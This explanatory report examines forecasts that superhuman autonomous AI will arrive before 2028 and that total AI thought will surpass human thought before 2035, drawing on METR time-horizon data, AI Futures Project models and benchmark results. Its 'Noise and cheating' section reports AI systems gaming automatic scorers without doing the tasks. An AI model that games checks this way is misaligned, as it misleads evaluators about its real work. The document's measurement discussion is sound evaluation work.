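# Forecasts that superhuman autonomous AI will arrive before 2028 and that AI thought will exceed human thought before 2035

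## What is being forecast, and by whom

The 2028 forecast is that artificial intelligence (AI) able to outperform the best humans at cognitive work, while acting without supervision, will exist before 1 January 2028. The 2035 forecast is that AI systems will together do a greater amount of thinking than all humans before 1 January 2035. Heads of AI companies, their employees and independent forecasters have made one or both forecasts, some much more carefully than others.

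The idea behind these forecasts goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes Good's passage at the start of "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Unlike the recent forecasts, Good's passage gives no date.

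### The basic terms

Superintelligence, the modern word for Good's machine, means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some authors also require it to outperform large organisations. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or a few years.

The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A company first trains a model and then runs it, a step called inference. Both steps take an enormous amount of arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Inference matters most for the 2035 forecast, because a model thinks only when it is running.

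Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If researchers find a training method that gets the same result from half the FLOP, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the time horizon a standard measure. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes.

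### What would make each forecast true

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has set out the most usable tests for the 2028 forecast as a series of increasingly capable AI milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the lowest, the automated coder, as the point at which an AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a higher one, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The highest, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

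TED-AI is the closest match for the 2028 forecast. A SAR would not satisfy the forecast, since it could lead the world in AI research and still be mediocre at other work, such as law. Many forecasters expect TED-AI to follow soon after a SAR, because a SAR could start building its successor, but this is contested.

Even the strictest definition is somewhat ambiguous. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is not quite the same standard, since a system might replace the average accountant and still lose to the best one. The 2028 forecast uses the harder standard. "Virtually all" also leaves room for disputes about exceptions. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy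 novels. A fair judge could probably accept novel-writing as an exception. Making things up is more serious, because somebody then has to check the output, which means the system is not working without supervision.

The first forecast requires only that superhuman autonomous AI exist before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its effects in the physical world, the point at which human decisions stop mattering, and an outright AI takeover. Mass unemployment could come much later, as Tao Lin, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, expects in an interview covered in УНІАН's *Доведеться жити на виплати*. Such an AI might exist for months inside one company before outsiders could confirm it, which would make the forecast hard to settle at the deadline.

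Unlike the 2028 forecast, the 2035 forecast requires a unit of thought, so that the amount of thinking a person does in a day can be compared with the amount a chip does. The choice of unit shifts the crossover date, when the AI total equals the human total, by years. A forecaster also has to decide whether to measure capacity or use. The forecast as worded is about thinking done, so an idle data centre would add nothing to the AI total.

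### Who expects superhuman AI, and when

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that, by simple extrapolation, AI could easily get "to or beyond the levels of the best humans by the end of 2027" at one job, AI research. He allowed another year or two for fixing remaining problems, followed by a tenfold acceleration of research by 2028, and he put the arrival of superintelligence at the end of the decade.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes, during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as one possible future among many. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later.

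The most likely year of arrival can be earlier than the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over everything after. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival before 2028 is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029. This forecaster could sincerely write a scenario in which arrival happens in 2027 while thinking it will probably happen later.

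The group has since moved its dates several times. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The dates moved much earlier in the update of 10 November. All the forecasters in that update now thought a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

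Lifland and colleagues say the biggest influence on their new dates was an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also say that they rushed their post and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the conclusions.

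The forecasters most closely associated with 2027 give the 2028 forecast roughly even odds. Their estimates are also recent. Lifland's median for a SAR moved quickly from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report about one company, and could move back. thezvi thinks the shift is in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

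Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 16 November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, so he was directly estimating something very like the 2028 forecast, though the year he gave ends six weeks before 2028 begins.

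Eleven days later Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Introducing the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo himself made a weaker claim, that full automation of AI research is "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and maybe comes in 2028 or 2029. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. The two men see the present in much the same way and disagree mainly about whether automated research on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating.

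Patel (2026) repeats in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* gives a fuller version, in which he predicts AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by that year. This bold forecast could be right even if the 2028 forecast is false.

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk posted, without giving a probability, that by the end of 2027 AI will do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus, who has twice offered to bet him a million dollars against such claims without getting a response, notes that Musk had earlier named 2025 for a similar milestone. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang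 said that what people do over the next year would matter greatly, but he gave no arrival date, so his remark can't be tested as a forecast about 2028.

Sorted by kind of claim and by where the date falls, the statements look like this:

| Who and when | Milestone | Kind of claim | Before 1 January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence by the end of the decade | Best guess | No; only automated AI research might be |
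| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI surpasses all humans during 2027 | Scenario, set in the most likely year | Yes in the story, no at the median |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), February 2026 | Early superintelligence in "a couple of years" | Remark | Borderline, about early 2028 |
| Musk, August 2026 | Anything digital at a superhuman level | Remark | Yes, just |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | Probability, 35–65% | Yes |
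| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Probability, about one third | Yes |
| Lin, November 2026 | Superhuman AI possible within 15 months | Personal forecast | Borderline, up to February 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI above any expert, through an intelligence explosion | Probability, around 20% | Window runs a year longer |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Prediction for 2030 | No |

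### Who expects AI to out-think humanity in total

At a summit in India on 19 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known forecast of AI thought exceeding human thought. He thought that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only "a couple of years" away and that, if so, data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everything outside them by the end of 2028 (ANI, *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch*, 2026). He hedged the forecast heavily, and Outlook Business reported that he acknowledged the projections could be wrong. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he repeated the late-2028 date at an investors' summit in March.

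People sometimes cite Altman for both forecasts, but his date, the end of 2028, fits only the 2035 one well. It is a year too late for the forecast that superhuman autonomous AI will arrive before 2028. It is six years earlier than the forecast that AI thought will exceed human thought before 2035 requires, at least if capacity is used as a proxy for the amount of thinking done.

Musk has repeatedly forecast when AI will surpass the total of human intelligence. In January 2026, as Fortune reported, he was "confident that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined". In July he told The Economist that this could happen in about five years, which points to 2031. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) covered that remark in September. Both dates fall well before 2035, but he gave no unit of measurement or calculation for either.

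Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contributed the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Lichtenberg recalls as describing a cluster of machines with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel prizewinners. The phrase doesn't specify when such a system would arrive, but in April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues counted Amodei among the company heads who expected artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level in all areas) within five years.

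Christiano made the most recent statement bearing on total AI thought in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). If this conditional extrapolation to late 2030 held, the 2035 forecast would come true years early under almost any unit used to measure thought.

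### Three meanings of exceeding human thought

"More intelligent than all humans combined" can mean at least three things, and the people above slide between them.

The claim that AI thought will exceed human thought can mean that AI will do more thinking in total. The 2035 forecast uses this sense, as do Altman's phrase about capacity inside and outside data centres and Musk's April 2024 remark about "the total amount of sort of sentient compute".

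Exceeding human thought can mean thinking better than any human. Musk switched to this sense during the Economist interview, when he moved from the sum of human intelligence to the gap between people and chimpanzees. That gap is in the quality of thought rather than the total, since a million chimpanzees together do a great deal of thinking but no algebra. The 2028 forecast is about quality in this sense.

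Exceeding human thought can also mean getting better results than humanity gets by working together, for example in science or in running an economy. Wang's expectation that AI could become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field" comes close to this. This meaning is the most demanding of the three, because results also depend on laboratories, experiments and institutions and don't grow in proportion to the amount of thinking. Aschenbrenner, who expects rapid progress, supposed that automation would multiply research effort about a million times but speed up algorithmic progress only about ten times, mainly because the extra researchers would have no extra computers for their experiments. He also passed on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading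 companies if more research effort helps so much.

Keeping the senses apart shows that the 2035 forecast does not need the 2028 forecast to be true. In the adding-up sense, AI passes humanity when

N × w > H

where N is the number of AI copies running, w is the amount of thinking one copy does compared with one average person, and H is the number of people, about 8 billion. Nothing in the formula requires any copy to be brilliant. If each did a tenth of a person's thinking, 80 billion copies would be enough. At ten times a person's amount, which a fast but ordinary system might manage, 800 million would do.

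The 2028 forecast could also come true without AI thought exceeding human thought. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, if they existed in 2027 and worked at human speed, would fulfill that forecast, but the formula would still put AI thought at less than 1% of human thought. AI thought could overtake human thought soon afterward if the AIs ran faster. Aschenbrenner expected 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, not long after the automation of AI research began. They would do as much thinking as 10 billion people, more than the world's population, though this figure relies on his rough assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute.

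In practice the two forecasts are more closely linked than they appear in the formula. Running all those copies costs money, and people will pay for far more inference from a system that does expert work than from one that needs constant correction. A weak system could pass humanity in total thinking only if it were useful or cheap enough for its owners to keep billions of copies busy. It is also unclear whether all of its output should count as thinking. If a model wrote the same flawed report a thousand times, a count by tokens would include all thousand copies.

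## Extrapolating task length to an autonomous superhuman coder

Most arguments for the 2028 forecast begin with programming. AI is better at programming than at most other work, and a company that had automated it could immediately use the extra labour to build better AI. Forecasters therefore first try to predict when coding will be automated. They usually measure how quickly METR's time horizon has been doubling and extend the trend until it reaches tasks that take a programmer a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the trend "has its flaws" but consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when coding will be automated.

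### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of these professionals attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience.

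Each AI system then attempts every task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever the value of k.

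An 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^k to equal 1/4. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and it is a smaller fraction if success falls off more gradually. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quoted METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

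METR also requires a task to be one coherent job. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can't be split up this way, because each fix exposes the next problem. So a work-year on the trend line has to mean a single project that would occupy one person for a year.

### From minutes to a work week

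METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR moved from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on the new set, and the first five rows below use those estimates.

| System | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
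|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

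In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published in April. Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR could measure with these tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimated growth rate depends a good deal on the fit's start date. The horizon's doubling time is 196 days for a fit starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The rate also depends on the tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of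 difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may result from changing the test.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If this secondhand account is correct, the fast trend held through most of 2026.

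A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. A forum essay from early 2026, also titled *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated the same rate, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result) takes up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets. This is plausible because a company can quickly multiply its spending on a small part of its budget, but spending on a large part can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown hadn't started by the autumn of 2026.

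### How far the line has to go

Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach a task of length L, in hours, is log₂(L/16). A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | Work-month | Work-year |
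|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 17 times | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate, April 2026 | 8 times | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 7 times | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 3.6 times | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The time horizon reaches one work-month before 2028 at the three faster doubling rates and about a week too late at the slowest, a difference too small to be meaningful. It reaches one work-year before 2028 only at the fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, because that requires a doubling time of 94 days or less. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, all of which is too slow, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

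The November numbers don't change this extrapolation much. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI released it in early September 2026, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028.

The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how long a task an AI must be able to do before it counts as a superhuman, autonomous coder. One argument for setting the threshold at a work-month is that programmers already break long projects into pieces, and an AI that reliably finished month-long pieces could perhaps also plan how they fit together. But the automated coder has to be good enough that a company would rather lose all its human engineers than stop using AI, and some engineers spend years on a single system, learning why it was built as it was. An AI that could do any month of that work in isolation might still be bad at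 the whole job.

Another reason to require tasks longer than a month is that the people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would as part of their regular job. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they take up to ten times as long. If they do take ten times as long, a work-month on METR's scale is about two days' work for someone who already knows the code.

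### Doublings that get shorter

The dates above assume a constant doubling time. The AI 2027 timeline model, which Lifland and other forecasters published with the scenario in April 2025, also allowed the doubling time to shrink. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does all the coding of the company's best engineer, much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. In one version, the forecasters chose the horizon they thought such a system would need and simulated how long METR's trend would take to reach it. Some simulations kept the doubling time constant, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which the forecasters called superexponential growth.

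They had two main reasons for allowing this. First, going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require several new skills, while going from one-year to two-year tasks may require hardly any, because somebody who can keep a project on course for a year can probably do it for two. Second, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.

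If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

With D at four months, the seven doublings from 16 hours to a work-year take about 21 months instead of 28. The horizon then reaches a work-year in December 2027 rather than July 2028, so this assumption alone puts it before the deadline. As n grows, the total time never exceeds 10 × D, so the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in July 2029.

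In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal mainly objected to this curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. In the example above, if AI had started with a horizon of 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, it would be 3,600 times further from the goal, but with the same four-month first doubling it would reach the work-year only 14 months later. If every doubling took four months, it would get there nearly four years later. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly when extended backwards, and that a graph the forecasters had shown to the public didn't come from their model.

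Lifland replied within days, accepting several of the technical corrections but defending the superexponential option on the conceptual grounds given above. Both sides seem partly right. The argument from infinite horizons shows that the curve must eventually bend upward if an AI is ever to beat humans at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that the bend is 10% per doubling, or that it had begun by 2025. When METR compared different curves on data up to March 2025, a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. The faster doubling since 2024 is some evidence for a bend, but it could just as well be a single change of pace, of the kind the essay on tenfold growth attributes to reinforcement learning.

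When tdo posted GPT-5's 25-minute figure, a commenter called β-redex replied that it was strong evidence against the superexponential model, which predicted four hours by the end of 2025. β-redex couldn't see how any company would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. No company is known to have done so, but according to Naam, Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had an 80% horizon of four hours. The curve was about three months early. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, and a steep ordinary exponential would pass through much the same point. Still, August 2025 was too soon to reject the superexponential model for being too fast.

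In the scenario itself, the AI Futures Project said events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than its median guess.

### The AI Futures Model and its moving medians

Around the turn of 2026 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The doublings come sooner if AI starts to speed up its own development, because effective compute then grows faster, and they slow down if companies run short of money or chips. Users still have to supply a required horizon and can still choose doublings that get easier as tasks lengthen. At first the new model gave later dates for automated coding than the old one, mainly because the group assumed less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

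The dates soon came forward again. When Kokotajlo moved his automated-coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons:

- They switched to METR's new task set, on which the trend is steeper.
- They added newly measured systems, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
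- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one.

By a rough calculation, the last two account for all of Kokotajlo's shift of roughly a year and a half. Going from Mythos Preview's four hours at 80% to a work-year takes nine doublings. That is about 49 months at the old rate and 36 at the new one, or just over a year less. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months.

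The faster rate is better supported than the lower requirement. METR's measurements support the faster rate, whereas Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may well be right, since watching a system do good work teaches a person something about what a coder needs. But this means Opus 4.6 shortened his timeline twice, because it also contributed to the faster rate.

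If task length at 80% reliability doubles every four months from Mythos Preview, it won't reach a work-year until March 2029, about nine months after the median Kokotajlo gave in April. The AI Futures Model can reach that length sooner because its doubling times can shorten. A reader who rejects that assumption but accepts Kokotajlo's other numbers should expect an automated coder later than he does.

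The group also cited evidence from outside the benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the automated coder in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies also kept insisting, in private as well as in public, that automated research was near, though the group gave this little weight.

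The group's November dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher also imply an automated coder in 2027, since a company that didn't need human researchers presumably wouldn't need human programmers either. But the group based that revision mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, and much less on the task-length trend.

### Noise and cheating

METR's January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. That is one reason Claude Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The other, Lee explains, is that METR needs some tasks a system can do and some it can't to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that "extremely noisy" was no exaggeration.

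Cheating adds further uncertainty. Systems sometimes satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, so METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs and rescore them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Counting it as failure seems fairer for an estimate of useful work, but it may understate what the system could do if it tried the task honestly.

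Large errors in the horizon produce smaller errors in the date, because the date depends only on the number of doublings. The two ends of Opus 4.6's interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at four months per doubling. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months. With errors of this size, the method can give some indication of the decade in which the automated coder arrives, but not whether it arrives before 1 January 2028.

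Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. If those people were all twice as slow as a typical engineer, correcting for this would halve every horizon and delay each forecast date by one doubling time, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could easily happen, since METR timed people on most of the short tasks but estimated the times for most of the long ones.

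### Reliability

When the Mythos Preview result came out in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% a low bar and asked for results at 95% or 99%. METR's answer to such requests is that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The fitted curve still gives some idea of the answer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which makes k equal to 1. On that curve, its 95% horizon is about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is rough, because a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its far end, but the gap between it and the 50% horizon of 16 hours is real enough to matter. Closing that gap would take 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at one doubling every four months.

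It is hard to say how much reliability an automated coder needs. Failures matter less in programming than in most work, because automatic tests catch many of them and a company can run the job again. A 50% success rate with good tests may be more useful than an 80% rate without them. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If that holds, requiring more reliability delays the automated coder by a fixed period but doesn't rule it out.

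### Benchmark tasks and real work

The harder objection to answer is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. Witkin lists differences from METR's own paper that show this. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

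The trend seems to extend beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth, though often from a very different level. METR now expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In the November update, METR tested judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, but an automated coder needs this skill less than the fully autonomous researcher that is supposed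 to come next, because somebody else can decide what the coder builds.

Naam estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the automated coder by five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and if the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too.

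OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Treating the tasks as three and six hours long and fitting METR's curve through the two points for each date gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in the autumn. That is a doubling time of about five months, slightly longer than the benchmark's. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 17.

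Two points are weak evidence for a trend, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If the pattern is real, Naam and the people he criticises could both be describing the data correctly. AI would be succeeding at much longer tasks than before about half the time, while the length of task that a researcher can hand over with some confidence would have barely changed. Kokotajlo requires the automated coder to succeed at year-long tasks 80% of the time, so his forecast depends on the slower trend speeding up.

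## What AI systems of late 2026 can do without human help

For the 2028 forecast to come true, AI must outperform the best humans and work without supervision. The best systems of late 2026 are much closer to outperforming the best humans than to working unsupervised. They have apparently solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but people still set up most of the work, discard the failures and find many of the mistakes.

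### Two benchmarks near their ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned from professional mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest, research-level problems make up Tier 4. When Epoch launched this tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems.

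A score this high leaves almost no room to measure better systems. The score is weaker evidence of research ability, because whoever wrote each problem already knew the answer. A researcher often has to find out whether a question has an answer and whether it is worth answering.

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees at each step. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning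 from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with reasoning switched off in the adapter, beats its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. This suggests that Astra loses points in the standard harness mostly because it forgets things, and only rarely because it can't understand a game.

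The lower figure, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from the standard harness. Many people, including TNW's reporters at first, compared Sol's score with the 99.9% instead. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. The higher figure is arguably better for comparing the model with people, since a person playing a game also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago.

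Astra, run at its maximum setting in the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. The baseline is the median among those who finished each level, and the players were about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The result therefore compares Astra with a typical person, while the 2028 forecast is about AI that outperforms the best people. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world.

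### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are better evidence than benchmarks, provided no one has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By February 2026 an OpenAI model had written probably correct proofs for at least five of the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

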